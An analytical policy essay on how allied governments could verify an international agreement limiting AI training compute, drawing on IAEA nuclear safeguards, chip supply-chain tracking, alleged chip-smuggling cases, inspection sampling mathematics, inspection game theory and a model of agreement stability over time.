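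After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear weapons material and facilities, and gave inspectors much wider access. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, inspectors noticed many identical distribution cabinets and an electricity supply far too large for such a factory. Tiny uranium particles on the clothes of hostages Iraq had held gave the first evidence of enrichment. Veterans of the wartime American bomb project then studied photographs of Tarmiya, which turned out to be an enrichment plant that used huge magnets.

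Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up the magnets soon after the first inspection team left. Inspectors followed the equipment to a military camp, where guards kept them out for three days while the equipment disappeared. They arrived at the next camp unannounced. Guards again refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

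In July 1991 Iraq admitted to having almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, so inspectors might have noticed a discrepancy years earlier if they had been able to compare the exporters' records with Iraq's declarations.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, the supplementary agreement that Argentina and Brazil have resisted. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including its plans for the next ten years, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and trade in specialised equipment.

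IAEA inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, at two hours' notice or less if they are already inspecting there. They can visit other places at 24 hours' notice to resolve a "question or inconsistency", though the state normally gets a chance to explain first. At an undeclared location they start by taking environmental samples, because nuclear work leaves particles that are hard to remove completely. In 2019 and 2020 they visited three undeclared places in Iran, and the IAEA reported finding man-made uranium particles at each.

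The agency also used to judge each facility separately, which could miss a state that kept accurate books at every declared plant but imported more uranium than those plants could use. It now assesses a state's nuclear programme as a whole, using satellite images and information about imports and research as well as inspection results.

The IAEA reports that the Protocol was in force in 144 states by June 2025. Even with these powers, the agency often cannot rule out secret work. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a full inspection agreement and the Protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

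Allies monitoring AI could copy the wider declarations by asking for chip orders, power contracts, building plans and lists of research teams, but they could not copy environmental sampling, because computation leaves no particles to collect. Once a secret training run has ended, the chips look the same as any others. The cabinets at Tarmiya suggest a partial substitute, which is to look for heavy electrical equipment, since it usually stays in a building after the machines have gone.

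### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding hidden data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of machinery. There are far more data centres, and over 80 per cent of the electricity they use goes to work other than AI. Some data centres run classified government networks, so their owners would resist visits even if the buildings contained no AI chips.

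Allies could extend the chip account from a single data centre to the whole supply chain. Suppose that factories have delivered a million chips. Members have declared 920,000, manufacturers have recorded 60,000 sales to outsiders, and auditors have certified 5,000 as destroyed. The remaining 15,000 are unaccounted for. If they were H100s in one cluster, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 193 days. Serial numbers would show who last bought them, but there could be an innocent explanation, such as late paperwork or faulty chips being returned to the manufacturer.

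The factory's own figures also need checking. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. The estimate would be loose, because factories discard many defective chips. A high reported defect rate could mean that a factory is secretly selling good chips it has reported as defective, or only that its production process is new.

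The chip inventory also needs a reliable starting count. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, millions of AI chips were already in use, and as far as they knew, nobody was tracking them centrally.

### What smuggling cases reveal

Recent prosecutions show how easily chips can be diverted from the destination on their shipping papers. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia chips to China. The papers allegedly named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence.

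One order covered 27 H100 servers worth about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips if each server held eight. That many H100s would take about 340 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, although the shipments also included older chips.

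In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers containing newer chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In a much larger case in March, American authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. American officials have also reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

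These are still allegations, and they cannot show how many smugglers escape notice. If the Lui allegations are true, customs records alone would have placed the 27 servers in Malaysia, but an inspector who asked to see them there would have discovered that the records were false. The State Department already checks some arms exports after delivery through its Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting for AI hardware. Speed also matters, because the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024 and the arrest came about two years later.

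A member government could legally buy chips for a secret project at home through a front company, so it would not need smugglers. Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware by unfamiliar firms. But most of these firms would be ordinary start-ups or cloud providers, and a careful government could split its order among several companies to avoid notice.

### Asking a chip where it is

A chip's response time could also help show where it is. MIRI describes a method in which servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A cheat can delay a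 reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it. Anyone who extracts the key can have a machine in Kuala Lumpur answer while the real chip works in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away. According to MIRI's 2026 summary, current chips are still not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

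Older chips could get a separate security processor inside a tamper-proof case. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop one in one to two years and fit it to existing chips in about another year. But someone has to find a chip before fitting the device, so this wouldn't uncover chips that a member is already hiding.

Location checks also can't reliably detect short moves. Moving a chip from a declared site to a secret one 30 kilometres away might change the reply time by only 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. The checks are therefore better at detecting exports to another continent than at detecting a secret project in a member's own territory.

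### Searching from outside

Other evidence can suggest where undeclared chips are in use. The scales below are rough judgements, because nobody has tested these sources against a government trying to hide an AI project.

| Source | What it could reveal | Useful scale | What might look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and serial numbers | Chips missing from all declarations | One server or more | Late paperwork or returned chips |
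| Factory output | More production than recorded sales | Thousands of chips | A high defect rate |
| Electricity and cooling | A large cluster in operation | Tens of megawatts | An ordinary data centre or cryptocurrency mine |
| Satellite images | New substations, cooling equipment and heat | Tens of megawatts | A factory or ordinary data centre |
| Staff movements | A specialist team forming | Dozens of researchers | A start-up or a university project |
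| Whistleblowers | A project's purpose and location | Any size, but likelier with more insiders | A misunderstanding or a grudge |
| Shared intelligence | Hidden orders, sites and intentions | Any size, if an agency has a source | A permitted military project |

Wasil and colleagues group remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as methods a state can use without the suspect's permission. They are fairly optimistic about satellites, because commercial images can show objects less than a metre across and infrared sensors can detect the heat from chips. But they list ways to hide a data centre, such as building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water or placing it inside a power station.

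Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful because they expect a cheating government to use smaller sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a government could probably put such a cluster in one of them without attracting attention. They think a search for hidden data centres might work if only clusters of more than 50,000 chips mattered. The later draft treaty that Scher helped write puts the detectable size at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The difference between these figures suggests that such estimates are uncertain.

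More efficient chips will make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, after three years, the work of that 6-megawatt cluster would need only about 1.5 megawatts (6 ÷ 1.6^3).

Allies can ask each other for electricity records, which rivals would have to steal. An auditor could compare each large grid connection with the business its owner has declared, the kind of comparison that first raised suspicions about Tarmiya. A member's government could still falsify the records, but it would need help from the electricity company and everyone there who knew the true figures.

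### People who know

A secret project needs engineers, and their movements may reveal it. If thirty well-known researchers leave their jobs within a few months, stop publishing and move to the same town, an alliance has reason to ask why. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to track specialists but warn about privacy and national sovereignty. Allies might also resent a register of their citizens' jobs, especially since most of the moves it recorded would be innocent.

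Whistleblowers can reveal what instruments can't detect, such as whether a cluster is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protection, anonymous channels and rewards. They cite an American programme under which people who report financial fraud receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who informed on the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after it settled for $415 million in 2016.

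A larger project has more people who might talk. If each insider independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99^n,

where n is the number of insiders. That gives about 39 per cent for 50 people and 95 per cent for 300. The 1 per cent is invented, and colleagues who share the same loyalties or fears do not decide independently. Governments can also keep the team small and watch its members' communications.

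Regular interviews are a partial solution, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. If auditors speak privately to many employees each year, an informant does not have to contact them and so stands out less. An engineer on a classified project would still risk prosecution at home, so members would have to exempt reports to the alliance from their secrecy laws. Some reports will be mistaken, for instance if the employee did not know the government had already declared the project.

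Intelligence services can protect their sources by passing on only part of what they know. In 1991 governments gave the IAEA edited versions of their information on Iraq, and a tip led inspectors to two buildings in Baghdad that held documents on the weapons project. An ally that shares such a tip may be admitting that it spies on another member. Members could reduce the embarrassment by agreeing that monitoring by satellite and similar means is legitimate, as the superpowers did in their arms treaties, and by giving sensitive reports to a small office within the inspectorate.

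### The challenge that nobody makes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and then negotiates managed access to the site.

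No government used this right in the Convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' explanation is that states do not invoke formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator. That would be a serious problem in an American-led alliance, where the great power might itself be the suspect.

The IAEA's experience suggests that leaving an inspection power unused can also make it less likely to be used later. The agency has long had the right to make "special inspections" at undeclared places. But by the time DFAT published its paper, about 2008, the agency had sought one over suspected undeclared activity only once, in 1993, in North Korea, which did not grant access. The longer the power went unused, the more governments regarded it as a last resort.

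A government also has practical reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence. The request may reveal an intelligence source, and the accused may respond with a challenge of its own. Allies face the same risks as rivals, and a request could also damage their relationship.

Allies could avoid public accusations by letting the inspectorate request the visit after a member gave it evidence in private. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that institutions are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge procedures in the Uppsala data. The Additional Protocol works similarly, since the agency requests access so that no rival state has to. An alliance could also give each member two or three visits a year to undeclared places without requiring it to state a suspicion. Members would then be used to exercising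 the right before they needed it in a crisis.

### Should an anomaly trigger a visit?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspections to start automatically when data from the proposed monitoring network shows unusual patterns, so that nobody has to accuse an ally. The rule for triggering inspections would be agreed in advance and would apply equally to small and powerful states.

Unusual patterns are common and secret projects are presumably rare, so most alarms would probably be false. If the system checked 500 large sites every week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, it would produce about 260 false alarms a year. If two sites hid a project and the system caught both, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms would be genuine. The WEU's inspectors made about 75 visits a year, so an alliance with a similar staff could not visit every flagged site.

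After an alarm, the member should therefore first have a chance to explain, as is normal for an inconsistency under the Additional Protocol. If a site's electricity use had doubled, for example, the member might have three days to explain why and provide contracts or logs. If the explanation did not match the other evidence, inspectors would visit the site without a vote. This would keep most of the proposal's political advantage while saving inspectors for unexplained cases.

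Governments would still argue about how sensitive the triggers should be, and a powerful member could lobby for a threshold too high for its own projects to reach. The system also depends on the data it receives, and the proposed network would rely partly on voluntary reports from computing sites, which a cheat would not send. The Alva Myrdal Centre thinks reporting and triggers could be applied to AI but expects governments to resist deeper access to systems and training data. If so, inspectors may be able to enter a building after a trigger but lack the records they need to judge what happened there.

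### What remains hard to find

A government could split a large project among many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s spread across 20 data centres, with 5,000 chips in each. Even if splitting the chips up made training 30 per cent more expensive, they think a state could easily afford it. Inspectors who found one cluster might mistake it for a modest commercial service. To recognise the project, they would need to discover that the sites were exchanging training data, or notice that all 100,000 chips were missing from the supply chain account.

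Chips sold before an agreement would be missing from that account if nobody had registered them. They would be slower than new ones but still useful in large numbers. Nvidia's older A100 has roughly a third of the H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so 30,000 A100s could do about the same work as 10,000 H100s. They would need more power and space, which might help inspectors find them. Ignoring old technology would be risky, as Iraq's use of magnets to enrich uranium showed. Thorne points out that modern computers and magnets could make that method far more effective, though some commentators dismissed it as obsolete because the United States had abandoned it decades earlier.

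Research into better training methods is even harder to detect. A team of thirty might test its ideas on 256 H100s, using only about 0.3 megawatts at the rate Scher and Thiergart give. It could also use declared chips and describe the work as product development. If its new method cut the computation needed to a third, a run that previously needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below a threshold of 10^26. The methods that Wasil and colleagues examine are meant to find unauthorised training runs and data centres, and such a team might need neither. Allies could require members to declare their research teams and let auditors interview the staff, but they would probably learn about an undeclared team only if one of its members talked.

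## How often to inspect and how much to sample

Inspectors cannot open every rack in a declared data centre or stay there all year. In 1963 the superpowers argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and both numbers came from politics more than calculation. An alliance can calculate how many items its inspectors should check and how often they should visit, but it must first decide how large a breach must be to matter and estimate how quickly a member could commit one.

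### How many racks to open

Suppose that an operator has secretly replaced the chips in 20 of a site's 1,000 racks with obsolete ones. If inspectors open n racks at random, each altered rack has a chance of 1 − n/1,000 of escaping, and the chance that all 20 escape is roughly (1 − n/1,000)^20. With N racks, r of them altered, and β as the highest acceptable chance of missing them all, the inspectors need

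(1 − n/N)^r = β, which gives n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

For β = 0.05, n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) ≈ 139.1, so inspectors should open 140 racks. This is slightly more than necessary, because they never open the same rack twice, so each unaltered rack they find makes the next one more likely to be altered. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives the exact formula, which shows that 138 racks would be enough.

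The number falls quickly as the breach grows:

| Altered racks among 1,000 | Racks to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 20 | 140 |
| 100 | 30 |

The number of racks inspectors need to open depends much more on the share of altered racks than on the size of the site. If a site had 10,000 racks and 200 were altered, inspectors would need to open 149.

The formula works only if inspectors choose at random from a complete list, the operator cannot move racks after the choice, and inspectors recognise every altered rack they open. If they recognised only half of the altered racks they opened, they would have to open about 280 racks to be equally sure.

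Inspectors also have to decide which r to plan for. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For chips, an alliance could use the number needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. At the speeds assumed earlier, that is about 7,900 chips, or 248 racks of 32. At a site with 3,125 racks, inspectors must open 38, or 1.2 per cent, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 248 altered racks.

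If inspectors open the same share of racks at every site, their chance of finding at least one altered rack stays at 95 per cent however the member spreads the altered racks. But the member might move unaltered racks from site to site ahead of the inspectors. The IAEA lists a similar trick, borrowing nuclear material from another facility during an inspection, among its known concealment methods. Inspectors could counter such moves by visiting several sites on the same day or by comparing serial numbers.

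Sampling works badly when a single item is enough for a breach. Avenhaus and Krieger describe stores of spent reactor fuel in Europe with 80 to 190 sealed casks. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements, and each element contains about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so breaking the seal on one cask would be enough for a breach. For a 90 per cent chance of finding one broken seal among 100, inspectors must check 90 seals. At five minutes each, this would take seven and a half hours, but a one-day visit may leave only two or three hours for it. Sampling has a similar problem with model weights, because one unrecorded copy is enough for a breach.

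### Catching a run while it lasts

Altered chips may still be in their racks when inspectors arrive, but a forbidden training run may be over. The run used as an example earlier would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. If it leaves no trace, one visit on a random day of the year has a detection probability of 29/365, or about 8 per cent. With k independent random visits, the probability is

1 − (1 − 29/365)^k.

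Twelve visits a year give inspectors about a 63 per cent chance of detecting the run, and 28 give them a 90 per cent chance. These figures assume that the member has only one site large enough for the run. If it had ten, and each visit covered one, inspectors would need almost 290 visits a year for the same 90 per cent chance.

Keeping records for longer helps far more than adding visits. If a site's logs still showed the run for 90 days after it ended, a visit on any of 119 days would catch it, and six visits a year would have a 90 per cent chance of catching it at a single site. If the logs lasted a year, one annual audit could cover every run, and the result would depend on how well the auditors could test the logs. But an annual audit might reveal a run eleven months after it ended, when the developer had already used or copied the model.

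When a breach leaves a lasting trace, inspectors can also make fewer visits and check more each time. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate the options for a store of 100 sealed casks, where inspectors may visit after each of the first three quarters and a thorough check at the end of the year finds any breach. To keep the expected time to detection at six months, inspectors could check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits, or 46 on each of three. A single visit involves the least work and travel, but it would take seven hours. If that meant staying overnight, more frequent, shorter visits may be cheaper.

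### Nuclear deadlines and their AI equivalents

Nuclear inspectors base their timetable on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these estimates and goals:

| Material | Time to make metal parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
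| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals applied to states where the agency had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For metal, the inspection deadline was at least three times as long as the time needed to convert it into weapon parts. An inspection could therefore meet the deadline but come after the state had made the parts, though the state would also have needed time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

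Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that experts disagreed widely about how fast detection should be and whether improving its speed mattered more than improving its sensitivity. According to a text published by the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA in practice gave more weight to whether inspectors had covered enough material than to whether they had done it on time.

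The agency's older criteria treated every state as if it might already have the plants to convert diverted material. According to the 2022 edition of its glossary, the agency now plans the frequency and intensity of its work separately for each state, based on factors such as the state's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors. An AI alliance could also visit members less often if they have few chips, as long as it applied the same published rule to everyone.

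The equivalent of conversion time in AI ranges from minutes to months. Ten thousand hidden H100s would need about 289 days for a forbidden run, so counting chips every three months would leave time to respond. Even monthly visits could come too late for a 29-day run. A one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors can therefore check chips through scheduled visits, but they need continuous records to detect training runs in time. For weights, members have to rely mainly on preventing theft.

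### When cheating stops paying

An audit does not have to be certain to catch a breach in order to deter one. Suppose that a member would gain g from an undetected breach and lose L if caught, compared with keeping the rules. If p is the detection probability, cheating brings an average of (1 − p)g − pL. The member does at least as well by complying if this is zero or less, so

p ≥ g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 4, the alliance needs a detection probability of 20 per cent. Three random visits a year to a single site would have a 22 per cent chance of detecting the 29-day run. An inspectorate as busy as the WEU's could make that many visits to each of 24 members.

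A 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a member that would lose, if caught, nine times what it might gain by cheating. If a powerful member expected to lose only half as much as it might gain, the chance would have to be 67 per cent, which would take 14 random visits a year. The members that are hardest to punish therefore need the most inspection, and in an American-led alliance the United States would be the obvious example.

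Avenhaus and Krieger explain that inspectors can use a fixed detection probability in place of a state's gains and losses only when they are dealing with a single state. IAEA officials nevertheless tried to use one detection probability for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". An alliance would face the same difficulty, because members are unlikely to agree on a published estimate of how tempted each is to cheat.

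The calculation also treats the member as a single decision-maker considering one breach. A member that tried five times, with a 20 per cent chance of detection each time, would have a 67 per cent chance of being caught at least once. A minister who expects to leave office soon may care less about L than the country does. L also deters the member only if it believes its partners will impose the penalty.

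### Why inspectors randomise

A regular schedule can be very good or useless, depending on how well the member can adapt to it. If inspectors came on the first of every month, a member could start a 29-day run just after one visit and finish before the next in most months. If they came every 28 days, at least one visit would fall during every such run, and this would take only 13 or 14 visits a year. But a member that doubled its chips could finish the run in about 15 days, between visits.

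Making one surprise visit in each calendar month also leaves a predictable gap after each visit. If inspectors came on 5 January, the member would know that they would not return before February. It could start a 29-day run that day and would need only about three days in February to finish it. The chance of a visit in those three days is about 11 per cent. Inspectors could prevent this by holding a lottery every day with a 12-in-365 chance of a visit. They would still average about twelve visits a year and would catch about 62 per cent of 29-day runs, whenever the member started.

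Randomising inspection dates also shortens breaches that continue until inspectors find them. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a year with one surprise visit and a thorough check at the end. If the visit always came at mid-year, a member could start a breach just after either check and continue for six months. If the inspectors instead choose the date at random, using the best probabilities, the expected time to detection falls to 12/e months, about 4.4. They never visit after mid-August, because a breach that began in January would by then have lasted too long, and the year-end check would soon catch one that began late in the year.

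If the member gains a fixed amount for every month that a breach goes undetected, the penalty has to outweigh only 4.4 months of gain under the best lottery, compared with six under the fixed schedule. The best lottery is the same whatever the sizes of the gain and the penalty, which is useful because governments can estimate them only roughly.

### Announcing the odds

An alliance could publish the chance that each site will be visited but keep the dates secret, so that visits still come as a surprise. This follows an idea from the economics of pricing, that a player can gain by announcing a strategy first and sticking to it, which the mathematician Michael Maschler applied to inspections in 1966.

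Unless the alliance commits to a detection probability, neither side has a stable choice. If the alliance expects a member to comply, it can save money by cancelling visits, but then the member has a reason to cheat and the alliance has a reason to inspect again. In theory, the member ends up cheating some of the time. If the alliance commits to a detection probability just above g/(g + L), the member can calculate that it does better by complying.

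Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, argue that this kind of leadership suits inspectors because an inspector can credibly announce a strategy, while a member that intends to cheat can hardly announce its plan. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, studied an inspector with a limited number of visits. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without a binding announcement, but after one, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as visits remain, instead of sometimes breaking them.

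Under an annual quota, such as the 18 inspections a year under New START, a state that has received its last inspection in October knows it won't be inspected again until January. To avoid this, an alliance could keep some visits outside the quota, or decide by daily lottery whether to inspect and accept that the total will vary from year to year.

According to Avenhaus and Krieger, announcing the odds makes no difference when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and usually little difference when inspectors may miss a breach but never report a false one. It matters most when false alarms are possible. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, looked for simple rules for designing inspections in that case and found that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the procedure in advance will comply.

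A member that receives three visits in a month may still suspect its partners of harassment. The alliance could address this suspicion by proving that it drew the dates fairly, for example by generating them from random numbers supplied by several members.

### Counting false alarms

A false alarm is an audit finding that points to a breach where there is none. The IAEA's 2001 glossary says that the agency usually sets the probability of a false alarm in its material accounts at 5 per cent or less. If an alliance audited 24 honest members every quarter at a 5 per cent rate, it should expect

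24 × 4 × 0.05 = 4.8 false alarms a year.

Each member would have about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 64 per cent chance in five years. The alliance as a whole would have less than a 1 per cent chance of a year without a false alarm.

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate must apply to the whole audit. If each audit consisted of ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about 40 per cent of honest members would fail at least one, and the alliance would have 38 or 39 false alarms a year. To keep the overall rate near 5 per cent, each test would need a rate of about 0.5 per cent.

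Auditors also have to choose how large a difference in measurements, such as power readings, to treat as suspicious. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more breaches. Suppose readings follow a bell curve when there is no hidden work, and hidden work raises them by 2.5 standard deviations. A threshold with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would catch the work about 80 per cent of the time. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1 per cent would give the alliance about one false alarm a year, but would reduce the chance of detection to 57 per cent.

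The alliance would do better to keep the 5 per cent threshold and repeat the test after each alarm. If the two tests are independent, an honest member fails both only 0.25 per cent of the time, or about one false alarm in four years. Together, the tests would still catch about 65 per cent of breaches. The repeat should use different equipment or evidence, because a faulty meter could cause the same false alarm twice.

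Auditors could also sort problems by size. The IAEA calls an inconsistency in the records a "discrepancy", and treats it as a possible "anomaly" if it involves at least a significant quantity. Under a similar rule, 40 missing chips would be a discrepancy and 7,900 a possible anomaly.

### An agreement with a clock

Even a well-designed inspection plan may become inadequate as the technology changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two rival countries that agree to pause developing more capable AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that one country is six months behind the other and that both keep acquiring chips during a planned 36-month pause. In the model, total computing power doubles every six months.

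The visible gap between the countries' AI systems stays the same during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to close the gap by cheating. A secret programme would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.

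Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out without a response, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A cheat that gets caught ends up in the race. The gain from cheating is then 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and the loss if caught is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so the formula above gives the detection probability needed for deterrence:

0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32 per cent.

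Monitoring produces an average of m findings per month. If the other country has w months to respond, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). As w shrinks, m must rise to keep that chance at 32 per cent. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
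|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time is about 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost each of them more than cooperation is worth.

Gan also varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
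|---|---:|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Response takes one month to organise | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The model applies only up to month 31.8, because by then the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. This limit does not mean that cooperation would fail in that month.

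Gan makes clear that the dates depend heavily on invented numbers. The payoffs are set for governments that see a fairly mild danger in racing. With the much higher risk of catastrophe used elsewhere in the paper, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by joining such a dangerous race, so its threat to race is not credible. Gan also assumes that briefly overtaking the leader is decisive, although in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced stage of AI first.

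In this model, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. An alliance that feared an irrational or desperate member would want a much higher chance of detection.

### From two rivals to twenty-four allies

The mechanism behind the clock applies to an alliance better than the dates do. Suppose a member's total computing power doubles every six months and it could use all of it for a forbidden run. The 29-day run would shrink to 14.5 days after six months and about a week after a year, raising the number of random visits needed for a 90 per cent chance of catching it from 28 to 57 and then to 115. Better training methods would shorten the run further.

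Allies should have less reason to cheat than the rivals in Gan's model, because overtaking an ally brings a smaller strategic gain. If the gain from an undetected breach fell from 0.7 to 0.2 and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, the necessary detection probability would fall to 12 per cent. The countries would need only about 2.3 months to respond, and cooperation could then last as long as the model applies.

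Similar strength, by contrast, makes an agreement harder to start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and the agreement would never begin at the original monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. Middle-sized allies with comparable programmes would therefore depend more on low monitoring costs than a clear leader and a distant follower would.

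Unequal benefits shorten the agreement too. In the main example, each country expects half of the strategic control that would result from a race. If the leader expected 55 per cent, cooperation would last only until month 10.8, and if it expected 60 per cent, only until month 2.9, because the follower would gain less from cooperating. The least satisfied country determines how long the agreement lasts, and a larger alliance is likely to have at least one member less satisfied than either country in a two-country agreement, although the others could offer that member chips or access to models.

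The cost per member depends on who inspects. If each of 24 allies paid to inspect the other 23, it would pay 23 times as much as a country with one partner. In Gan's example, even doubling the cost rules out cooperation. With a joint inspectorate, the 24 members would share the cost of inspecting 24 programmes, so each would pay about as much as a country in the two-country model.

An alliance would probably respond more slowly than a single rival, because several governments would have to agree. In Gan's example, each month of delay reduces cooperation by about four months. After a single breach in the model, the other country restarts its programme and the agreement ends, whereas 23 allies could punish one member and continue to cooperate among themselves.

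The model's most serious omission for an alliance is false alarms, since Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. If two honest countries were each audited quarterly, and each audit had a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the first 18 months would be about 46 per cent. If every alarm restarted the race, almost half of such agreements would fail in that time even though neither country had cheated.

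Gan suggests that a long agreement could include a detection standard that tightens over time. An alliance could apply this by recalculating the number of visits whenever members update their chip registers. But if visits doubled every six months, there would soon be more than any inspectorate could handle, so members would have to use the first year or two to install the continuous records that can replace most visits.

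## What follows a suspicious finding

Suppose a quarterly count at a member's data centre comes up 8,000 chips short, slightly more than the 7,900 that could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. The member may have moved the chips and sent the paperwork late, or it may be building a secret cluster. Inspectors cannot tell which from the count alone. The alliance needs a procedure for finding out quickly without treating an honest member as a cheat.

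### From a question to a decision

A full procedure would have six steps:

| Step | Who acts | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Inspectorate asks, member answers | Is there an innocent explanation? |
| Repeat visit | Inspectors, preferably a different team | Does other evidence support the answer? |
| Technical finding | Head of the inspectorate | What happened, and how certain is it? |
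| Political judgement | Member governments | Was it a breach, and how serious? |
| Remedy or penalty | Member governments | What must the member do or lose? |
| Restored standing | Inspectors check, governments decide | Has the member put things right? |

The procedure starts with a question because even 24 honest members could produce about five false alarms a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a member up to ten days to answer. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which borrows much of the Convention's procedure, requires an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an answer within five days. They think even five days may be too long.

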